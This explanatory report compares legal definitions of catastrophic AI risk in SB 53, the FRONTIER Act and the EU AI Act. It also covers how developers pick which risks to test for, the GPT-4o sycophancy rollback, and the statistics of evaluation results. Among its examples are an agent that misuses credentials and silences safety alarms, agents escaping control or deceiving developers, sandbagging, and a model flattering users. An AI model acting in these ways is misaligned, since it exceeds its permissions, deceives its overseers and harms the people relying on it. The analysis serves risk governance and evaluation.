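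The act excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes together with other software if the model's own contribution was not material. The most important exclusion is for information that anyone can find in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, meaning a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer is thus not responsible for a model that repeats a textbook, but it can't excuse its model's answer by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same one. The exclusion is harder to apply when a model gathers facts from forty papers, puts them in order and works out why the user's last attempt failed. Every fact may be public, but the help isn't available anywhere in a similar form, and the uplift trials described earlier try to measure this kind of help.

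### What the definition is for

SB 53 requires a large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer must follow that framework and summarise its assessments when it releases a model, but the law doesn't order it to find every catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. So the developer first judges what is foreseeable, and the state can object afterwards. Only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

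Legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opposition. The changes the committee lists include cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, merging a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", and limiting which accidents developers must report. For example, developers must now report loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent escaped and hurt nobody, the developer would have to report it only on some other ground, such as the agent deceiving the developer in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This limit is questionable because regulators could learn of a danger from a harmless escape before anyone is hurt.

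The act leaves duties under other laws in place. The water company's customers couldn't sue under SB 53, but they could still sue for negligence.

### Misleading statements and the good-faith rule

Under SB 53, a developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead about whether they follow their frameworks. A late change to the bill added an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

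Both conditions, good faith and reasonableness, have to hold. Suppose the developer's agent misused credentials in 3 of 500 test runs, and the developer sells the agent to operate a large city's chlorine supply, where a failure could injure thousands. The developer announces that its tests found no sign of the agent exceeding its permissions. If the managers who approved this statement had heard about the three runs, they didn't make it in good faith. If nobody had opened the logs, the managers believed the statement, but it must also have been reasonable to make it without opening them. A rule about honesty therefore also covers some of what a developer should have known.

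If the developer had competently examined all 500 runs and found no misuse, it would probably be legally safe, even if the agent later turned out to have the flaw. Reporting "no misuse in 500 runs" would be safer than announcing that the agent stays within its permissions, because the report would remain true whatever happened later.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), discussed below, has a weaker rule. A developer may not "knowingly" include an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in the report it publishes with a model. The developer with unread logs would not break this rule, because it didn't know its statement was inaccurate. The bill also includes the same good-faith exception as California's law, but the exception has almost no effect in the bill because people rarely make statements they know to be inaccurate in good faith. The House rule is also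 narrower because it covers only that report, while California's covers statements anywhere, including interviews and advertisements.

### How the other definitions differ

The FRONTIER Act of July 2026, sponsored mainly by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, uses the same trigger words and size of harm as California's law. But it adds cyber weapons to the first pathway and replaces "expert-level" help with help "that is not publicly available". It also defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as one that is "present or impending". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model because of such a risk. The developer could then demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and afterwards go to the federal courts in Washington.

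The bill also defines how much risk is acceptable. A developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This resembles Learned Hand's formula for negligence, but it weighs the model as a whole rather than each precaution. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $100 billion and an expected catastrophic loss of $10 billion, which a $5 million safeguard would halve. The model would pass the bill's test without the safeguard, but under Hand's formula the developer would be negligent to omit it, because it would reduce the expected loss by $5 billion.

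Anthropic has circulated a draft AI bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, relaying a Politico report of 16 October 2026, says the bill would let the government block a model only if it poses a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of harm on the Californian scale. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), gives the trigger as "foreseeable, near-term", which could be somewhat looser. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge.

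The European Union's AI Act instead defines a "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models as one that is specific to their high-impact capabilities and can spread at scale. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market because of the models' reach, or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. An industry code of practice sets out a procedure for identifying these risks.

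For AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring or medical care, the same act also refers to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For instance, a provider of software that ranks patients for surgery would have to consider that busy staff might stop checking the ranking.

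| Law or draft | Trigger words | Size of harm | Pathways covered | Who judges | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "foreseeable and material risk" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes; evading control | Developer first; attorney general can sue | In force |
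| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Developer first; attorney general can sue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | "foreseeable and material risk"; for a halt, also "present or impending" | As in California | As in California, plus non-public help with cyber weapons | Developer and licensed assessors; Secretary of Commerce for a halt, then the courts | Before House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
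| Anthropic's draft, power to block a model | "foreseeable, imminent" | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; evading control | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" | No figure; significant impact on the Union market | Health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, society as a whole | Developer first; European Commission | In force |
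| EU AI Act, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" | "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" | No figure | Any use outside the intended purpose | Provider of the system first; national authorities | Enacted; the main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet |

### One cyberattack under each definition

Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model is very good at attacking the software banks use to move money. Its security team thinks there is a 10% chance that, within three years, criminals will use the model in an attack that destroys $1.2 billion worth of data and equipment in the United States and Europe. (At exactly $1 billion the American definitions wouldn't apply, because they all require more.)

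In California, whether the risk is legally catastrophic depends on how closely the criminals direct the attack. If they direct it step by step, with the model as their assistant, the risk probably doesn't qualify, however large the damage. It does qualify if they give an agent a target and leave it to work alone, provided that 10% counts as "material". The three years make no difference. The result in New York should be much the same.

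Under the FRONTIER Act, the risk counts in both cases if the model's help isn't publicly available and malicious code is a "cyber weapon", a term the bill doesn't define. The developer would then have to cover the risk in its framework. It is less clear whether the government could halt the model, because an attack up to three years away hardly sounds "impending". But the bill applies the word "present" to the risk, and a model that can give this help today arguably poses the risk today. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would make nearly every catastrophic risk imminent, and the word "imminent" would then exclude almost nothing.

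Anthropic's draft covers cyberattacks, apparently whether or not a human directs them, and the damage is large enough. The obstacle is timing. If the 10% is spread evenly over 36 months, the chance of an attack in any given month is about 0.3%, and the expected loss is only about $3.3 million a month, compared with $120 million over the three years. Because the risk is the same each month, it may not become imminent until somebody notices an attack being prepared. The judge would then have a good reason to stop the model, but perhaps very little time to do so.

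In the European Union, this very likely counts as a systemic risk. Offensive cyber ability is a standard example, and the definition covers the attack even with human direction and a three-year horizon. The developer would have to assess and reduce the risk, although the law doesn't specify how much reduction is enough.

The definitions differ in this way partly because they serve different purposes. SB 53 and the European rules set out what developers must assess and report, while the reported trigger in Anthropic's draft limits when the government can stop a product. A high bar is easier to defend for stopping a product than for requiring assessment and reporting. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

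### Narrow or broad

Supporters of narrow definitions argue that a company facing penalties needs to know what it has to look for. A threshold of 50 people or $1 billion gives it clearer guidance than "negative effects on society as a whole." A short list also directs scarce specialists to the worst dangers. And when officials can use a definition to take a product off the market, vague wording gives them a lot of power. CNA reports, for example, that in June 2026 Washington forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. That experience may be a good reason for a precise rule, but it also gives Anthropic an interest in a narrow one.

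Industry groups add that differing definitions are expensive. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned at a December panel that states could define AI products differently and leave developers uncertain. He thought inconsistent rules would burden smaller businesses most. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate concerns uniform rules across all state AI laws, so it is of little help in deciding how narrow a definition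 of catastrophic risk should be. The point about small businesses also has limited force here, because the heaviest duties in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply only to large developers.

The figures also provide less certainty than they appear to, because they specify only how big a disaster must be. A developer still has to guess what "foreseeable" and "material" mean.

The argument for broader definitions is that the thresholds miss some harms. A faulty agent that kills 20 people in each of ten hospitals on different days might cause no single incident large enough to count. Surveillance that spreads gradually, or a steady loss of skill among people who rely on a model, might not cause one either. Baker Botts observed in November 2026 that no incident the leading laboratories had recently disclosed had caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The harm people have suffered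 so far therefore falls below the thresholds, though the definitions can still be useful because they concern risks, and a harmless incident can reveal a very large risk.

Defenders of narrow definitions can fairly reply that negligence law handles smaller harms, such as the hospital deaths. But it is poorly suited to gradual harms, because often nobody can identify a specific injury, when it happened and which model caused it.

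A sensible law would probably define risk broadly when it sets out what developers must look for, and narrowly when it sets out what the government may stop. An unnecessary search usually wastes only some staff time, while a mistaken halt can deprive customers of a product they depend on. The FRONTIER Act has this structure, though its broad definition still includes the thresholds and the single-incident condition.

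### The Senate's duty of care and the state of the federal bills

In mid-September 2026, US senators were debating a "duty of care" that would do without a detailed list of risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators were Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The senators were also discussing what role federal courts should have if the government wanted to block a model, and whether to stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

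Reuters could not determine what would count as "reasonable". Without a definition, the duty would work much like negligence, except that the government could demand an explanation before anyone got hurt. The duty could also cover mid-sized harms that a list of catastrophes leaves out. But Thune and Klobuchar both spoke of the most serious threats, so the final text might well have set its own threshold.

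The talks didn't get that far. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill might arrive as early as the following week. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said any committee vote on a text would have to wait until after the November elections. The Democrats then won both chambers. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Cruz was hoping in late November for common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress", which suggests he no longer expected this one to pass a law.

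LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on 23 July and lists no later action. Trahan is now rewriting the bill, whose July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Her outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A state could then add gradual or mid-sized harms to the federal definition. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the start of December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

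On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on the core ideas for a federal law, and no agreement on whether it should override state rules. President Trump, who has resisted new regulation, can veto any bill Congress passes. Unpassed bills lapse when Congress's term ends in early January 2027, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

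## How developers decide which risks to test for

Most of these laws let the developer make the first judgment about which risks are foreseeable, and the developer bases its tests on that judgment. If it doesn't identify a danger, there will be no test results for it, so when a system card doesn't mention a problem, that may be only because nobody tested for it.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has published one of the more explicit rules for drawing up the list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety framework, names a few "Tracked Categories" of dangerous ability, which the company measures at every major release. An ability qualifies if the risk it creates meets all five of these criteria:

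- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those attackers, using tools such as those of 2021.
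- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can repair it.

In April 2025, three groups of abilities met OpenAI's criteria for setting thresholds: those useful for biological and chemical weapons, those useful for cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). OpenAI put five others in "Research Categories", for which it promises to work on threat models and tests but has not yet set thresholds. These are acting for long periods without human direction, self-replication, deliberate underperformance in tests ("sandbagging"), undermining safeguards, and help with nuclear and radiological weapons.

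OpenAI says Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria. According to *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison of the companies' frameworks by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Meta requires a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new and irreparable. OpenAI adds that the risk must be measurable.

### What "measurable" leaves out

There is a good reason for this criterion. A capability threshold is a promise to act when a model reaches a certain level, and a company can't keep that promise if it can't tell what level the model has reached. But how hard a harm is to test for has little to do with how bad it would be. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons down to a Research Category partly because much of the relevant expertise is classified, so that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. (It also pointed to physical barriers, such as getting hold of fissile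 material.)

The criterion also favours abilities over tendencies, because OpenAI asks for a *capability* evaluation. A model that can break into more systems than its predecessor is more dangerous, and evaluators can count those systems. Flattering a user in distress, by contrast, does not demonstrate a new ability. OpenAI defines sandbagging and undermining safeguards partly as tendencies, and lists them only among the Research Categories.

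Persuasion is now on neither list, though the first version of the framework, in December 2023, tracked it on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI explained in 2025 that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that key risk areas were being "downgraded and excluded". Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the revision as a whole, and that some praised its clearer categories.

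Whether a developer judges a harm severe can depend on what it can measure. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot caused these signs. But if it had gravely harmed 1% of those people, that would be 5,600 people, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at "thousands". If it had gravely harmed 0.01%, that would be 56. A developer that can't tell these two cases apart before release can't say whether the harm is severe, and a harm that affects a small share of hundreds of millions of users may fail the severity criterion because nobody has counted it.

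### One risk, several answers

Other companies considered the same risk in 2025 and came to different conclusions. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic consulted experts about highly persuasive models and decided that the ability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments. Anthropic named weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research as its most pressing risks and kept cyber operations under evaluation. Google DeepMind tracked harmful manipulation, along with weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and, in an exploratory way, misalignment. It said it chose these areas based on "early research" but did not describe a formal method.

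OpenAI then listed manipulation as a risk again in a new framework, but did not commit to testing for it before release. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with California's law and the European rules, covers cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It adopts California's scale of harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, which is far below the thousands of deaths in the older document. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing beforehand.

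| Document | Date | Manipulation or persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 1 | December 2023 | Tracked, from low to critical |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | Dropped as not meeting the criteria |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | May 2025 | Left out as not well enough understood |
| EU code of practice | July 2025 | Always included |
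| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 | September 2025 | Tracked |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | May 2026 | Included, with no defined levels |

The five criteria survived this change because the new document was added alongside the old one. On publishing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI did not plan a real revision of the framework until August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* notes that the company had dissolved the team responsible for the framework a month earlier. Anthropic has also replaced the version in the table since then.

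### The procedure in the European code

The European code of practice, a voluntary means of complying with the AI Act, removes some of this discretion. A developer that signs it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation (text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*).

The developer must also search for other risks. It lists candidates under the headings in the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, from public health to society as a whole. It draws on information about its own and similar models, including accidents and near misses, and on information that doesn't depend on any model. The code suggests gathering the latter from literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, and interviews with experts or ordinary people, including vulnerable groups. The developer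 then analyses each candidate's nature and possible sources, such as the model's abilities, its tendencies and the tools it can use, and decides which candidates are systemic risks.

For every risk that remains, the developer writes scenarios in which the harm could happen and uses them to guide its risk modelling. Its tests must include some open-ended exploration, in case the model does something nobody thought of. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers must complete the whole process before releasing a model and before a significant update, and repeat it until every risk is acceptable.

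The risk that a flattering chatbot harms its users' mental health illustrates this process. Public mental health is among the code's examples, so the risk should at least make the list of candidates. Flattery can also reach many people, since about 500 million were using ChatGPT every week in April 2025. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker chatbots flatter people too. A developer could therefore drop the risk at this stage without breaking the code, but only after considering it.

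The code normally requires developers to define measurable levels of each risk, but it allows other criteria for risks that don't suit such levels. That exception doesn't apply to the four mandatory risks, so signatories must define measurable levels for all four, including manipulation. OpenAI signed the code but has published none for manipulation. Its public document is only a summary of the framework it sends to the European AI Office, so the full version may contain them.

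### Methods from nuclear power and aviation

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving developers less freedom to exclude a risk. The researchers, who mostly work at SaferAI, an organisation that has analysed companies' safety policies, found that those policies largely left out the methods used in other dangerous industries. A developer would start from published catalogues of AI risks and could exclude a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. The developer would also have to justify and document the decision.

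This reverses the default in OpenAI's framework, which keeps a risk off the main list until it has met five criteria. Under the proposal, a risk stays on the list until somebody has a strong reason to remove it. But scientists rarely agree about anything as new as a frontier model, so a developer that applied the rule literally could exclude almost nothing, and its staff would have to spread their time over a very long list. A workable version would probably require a brief assessment of every risk in the catalogue and thorough tests of far fewer.

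Catalogues contain only known risks, so the proposal adds open-ended red-teaming, in which company staff and outsiders look for new dangers without a list of categories. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. A developer might have removed dangerous biology from the training data and concluded that the risk was resolved. Once a user can paste in many papers, the model can learn the biology from them, and the developer has to redo its assessment.

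The last step is risk modelling, which breaks the route to a harm into stages whose probabilities people can estimate. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which trace the consequences of an initial fault, and fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to its possible causes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the water company's agent meets a locked file in 20% of its jobs, that a usable login is within reach in 10% of those cases, and that the agent then uses it 30% of the time. Multiplied together, these rates give the 0.6% misuse rate from the original test. At 10,000 jobs a year, that is 60 misused logins. If one in 100 of these silences a safety alarm, and one silenced alarm in 1,000 coincides with a chlorine leak, the expected number of poisonings is 0.0006 a year. A single water company might accept that risk, but a developer with 1,000 such customers should expect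 a poisoning about every 20 months.

The exercise also helps identify what to test. The developer can't do much about chlorine leaks, but it can measure how often the agent uses a login it finds, and reduce that rate from 30%. Most of the other figures would be guesses, and the final number could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But drawing the tree would still make it hard for a developer to overlook misuse of credentials as something to test for.

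### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it was sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times.

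OpenAI trains such a model by rewarding responses that score well on several signals. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

The update did well in the tests OpenAI had. It got mostly good results on fixed sets of questions covering maths, coding, personality and general usefulness. It was also among the highest-scoring candidates on safety evaluations, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but those evaluations mostly concerned harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, where a small group of users tried the new version, people preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day.

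OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but says that sycophancy was not explicitly flagged during its hands-on testing. This is hard to reconcile with the Times account. Employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion never became a formal finding.

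OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but hadn't turned this work into a launch test. Managers therefore had to weigh good numbers against the impressions of a few testers, and they relied on the numbers. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. Chief executive Sam Altman said "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, so the previous version had the problem too.

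In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It later said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a rough measurement or testers' impressions. It also planned an optional early trial for some users and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

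### Was the risk known?

Whether OpenAI knew of the risk from GPT-4o depends on how broadly one describes that risk. OpenAI knew that chatbots can become sycophantic. A researcher had described the danger in 2021, OpenAI had published principles instructing its models to avoid it, and by the company's account, staff had been discussing it in connection with GPT-4o for some time.

Whether OpenAI knew that this particular update was sycophantic depends on which account is right. If a team was discussing the model's sycophancy before the launch, people in the company knew. If testers only sensed that something was off, the problem was still knowable without much effort. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022 and OpenAI was already working on its own, so claiming that no method existed would be a weak defense.

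The harm to vulnerable users is less clear. In March, Altman and other leaders had received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did, but the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had tested an earlier model in 2020 with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and some of its answers alarmed her. She told the Times that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". This is good evidence of the general danger, but much weaker evidence of how many people a given update would hurt. Neither account links a particular injury to the few days this update was live.

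Hindsight could also make the testers' warning look more significant than it was. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and neither account gives the number that testers had also found slightly off. If testers had said this about most of the updates and the others had turned out fine, the managers had less reason to expect a problem with this one. That would partly excuse them for overruling the testers, but not for lacking a test that a competitor had built three years earlier.

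### Orphan risks

The broader criticism is that companies choose lists of risks that suit them, leaving no one responsible for whole classes of harm. Maynard's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. (Maynard rewrote the paper from a draft he made with Anthropic's model Fable 5.) He finds four filters that determine which risks stay in the frameworks companies write for themselves: whether a risk is measurable, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit it, and how much it would hurt the company competitively. He calls the gap between a company's own list and the regulators' list the "safety differential".

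Maynard's main example is persuasion. After OpenAI dropped it from its framework in 2025, the company still had policies against manipulation, but outsiders could no longer hold it to a published threshold or follow its reasoning from one version to the next. Manipulation returned in 2026. Maynard sees little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown, and attributes the change to the law. His explanation is convincing for OpenAI, because the company describes the new document as a way of meeting its legal obligations. It is much harder to establish from published frameworks that competitive cost influenced a decision, because no company would write that a risk was too expensive to track.

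OpenAI had already answered this kind of criticism in a footnote to its 2025 framework. It said that its other safety work covers many less severe harms, and that it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. The principle seems right, since a team trying to prevent a pandemic shouldn't have to use the same thresholds and meetings to deal with complaints about rude chatbot replies.

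But the reply holds only if someone else is testing for the other harms. In April 2025, OpenAI was not testing for sycophancy at launch, although its own principles discouraged sycophantic behavior. OpenAI later added a sycophancy test, which made the reply stronger.

### Left out on purpose, or never considered

An outsider usually can't tell from a published framework whether the company considered a missing risk and decided against testing for it, or never thought of it. Persuasion in 2025 was a deliberate omission, and OpenAI published its reasons, so others can dispute them. Sycophancy fell between the two cases. OpenAI had considered it and agreed that it was bad, but there is no sign that anyone decided it didn't need a launch test, and the work seems simply to have been unfinished.

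A dated list of candidate risks, including the rejected ones, would show the difference. An entry for sycophancy, written in January 2025, might have recorded that a competitor had a test and that OpenAI was still developing its own. It might also have specified that, until OpenAI's test was ready, the tone team would check each release and its objection would stop a launch. Later readers could see that OpenAI had considered the risk and judge whether the stopgap was reasonable. Managers could also have followed the entry in April when the tone team objected.

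The European code goes some way towards requiring such a record. Before release, a signatory must send the AI Office a report that describes how it identified risks and justifies its conclusions about them. It must also document the key decisions in its assessment and provide that documentation on request. The reporting rule doesn't specifically require a list of rejected candidates, so a company could comply by describing its method well while saying little about the risks it excluded. Campos and colleagues would require a written justification for each exclusion. The date of the justification matters as much as its content, because it is easy to come up with a reason for skipping a test after an accident.

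## What a test result does and does not establish about risk

After running its tests, a developer has to interpret the scores. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a set of questions about failed biology experiments, and specialists correctly answer 60%. Getting from those figures to a decision about release takes several inferences, any of which could be wrong.

The developer first infers an ability from the score. A model that beats specialists on such questions can probably help troubleshoot real experiments, unless the questions are bad or the model saw the answers in training. The developer must then estimate the chance that this ability leads to harm. That depends on how many people want to make a biological weapon, whether they can get the materials, whether the safeguards stop them, and whether a novice has the manual skill to follow good advice. Finally, the developer must decide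 whether that chance is acceptable, given what further safeguards would cost and what other users would lose. The biology test gives good evidence of the ability, a little evidence about the chance of harm, and none about what is acceptable.

### Ruling in and ruling out

Testers learn more from a success than from a failure. If a model builds a working attack on a well-protected browser without help, and the scoring is sound, then they know it can do so. If it fails, they know only that it failed with the prompts, tools and time it was given. Another team might have let it run for a week, given it better bug-finding software, or trained it on similar problems first. Evaluators call such efforts to bring out a model's abilities "elicitation."

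How much a model's failure on a test should reassure anyone depends on how thoroughly the testers tried to elicit the ability. Suppose a developer thinks before testing that there is a 20% chance its model has some dangerous ability. If the testers would bring out the ability 90% of the time when it exists, a failure lowers the chance to about 2%. If they would bring it out only 30% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to about 15%. In both cases, the system card could contain the same sentence stating that the model didn't complete the task.

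A developer therefore needs a convincing demonstration to conclude that a model has reached a threshold, and an argument to rule it out. The best arguments for ruling it out use tasks easier than the feared one, because a model that can't do those despite strong elicitation is unlikely to manage the harder task. The developer also needs a margin, since users will keep finding better prompts and tools for months after release. In a worked sketch, Buhl and colleagues allow for a year of such improvements and for further training with more than a tenth of the computation used originally. Beyond that margin, the developer has to make the argument again.

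"Cannot rule out" covers everything in between, so it is ambiguous. A company may use the phrase because its model succeeded at every available capability test, leaving none that could show a limit, or because it has tested the model little or not at all. Since the phrase can reflect the amount of testing as well as the model's abilities, a reader needs to know which tests the model took before deciding how worried to be.

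### What a thousand clean runs allow

Some of the uncertainty comes purely from the number of runs. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 independent test runs and never uses a login without permission. If its true rate of misuse is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the record doesn't exclude at the usual 95% level:

$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 0.003.$$

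As a shortcut, statisticians divide 3 by the number of clean runs to estimate the upper bound on the failure rate. If customers use the agent 10 million times, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 misused logins. The real number could also be zero, because 1,000 runs can't reliably distinguish a perfect agent from one that fails once in 2,000 attempts. To lower the upper bound to one expected failure in 10 million uses, the developer would need about 30 million clean runs.

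The upper bound also assumes that the runs are independent. A thousand runs often consist of 50 tasks repeated 20 times each. If the agent does much the same thing whenever it meets a given task, the developer effectively has 50 observations, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

The developer in the earlier example saw misuse in 3 of 500 runs, or 0.6%. The 95% interval is about 0.12% to 1.7%, so the colleague who predicted 6,000 cases in a million runs should have said between 1,200 and 17,000.

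Tests of dangerous abilities are often much smaller, because each attempt may take hours of computing and expert marking. If a model succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is roughly 7% to 65%. How much that width matters depends on whether an attacker can try again. With a success rate of 7%, someone who can make 30 attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. With a rate of 65%, three attempts give a 96% chance. A model with either rate is dangerous if attackers can keep trying without consequence. But if the first failed attempt sets off an alarm, the model with the 65% rate is much more dangerous, and ten runs can't show which one the developer has.

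All these calculations assume that the test cases resemble real use. In the risk model from the previous section, the agent misused a login in 0.6% of jobs partly because a usable login was within reach in only 10% of the cases where it met a locked file. At a company whose staff keep passwords in a shared folder, a login might be within reach in half of those cases, and the same agent would then misuse logins in 3% of jobs. More test runs would measure the rate in the test cases more precisely, but they would not make those cases more like real use. If the test environment contained no logins at all, even a million clean runs would not show whether the agent would use one.

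### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

A developer can learn more from a small sample than the number of failures in it. A model doesn't always give the same answer to the same question. A request for a dangerous recipe may produce a refusal nearly every time and instructions once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. A developer can estimate it even for a query that has never produced a harmful answer, for instance by calculating how likely the model was to write a particular harmful sentence.

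Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, among the worst queries, this level tends to follow a simple rule:

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

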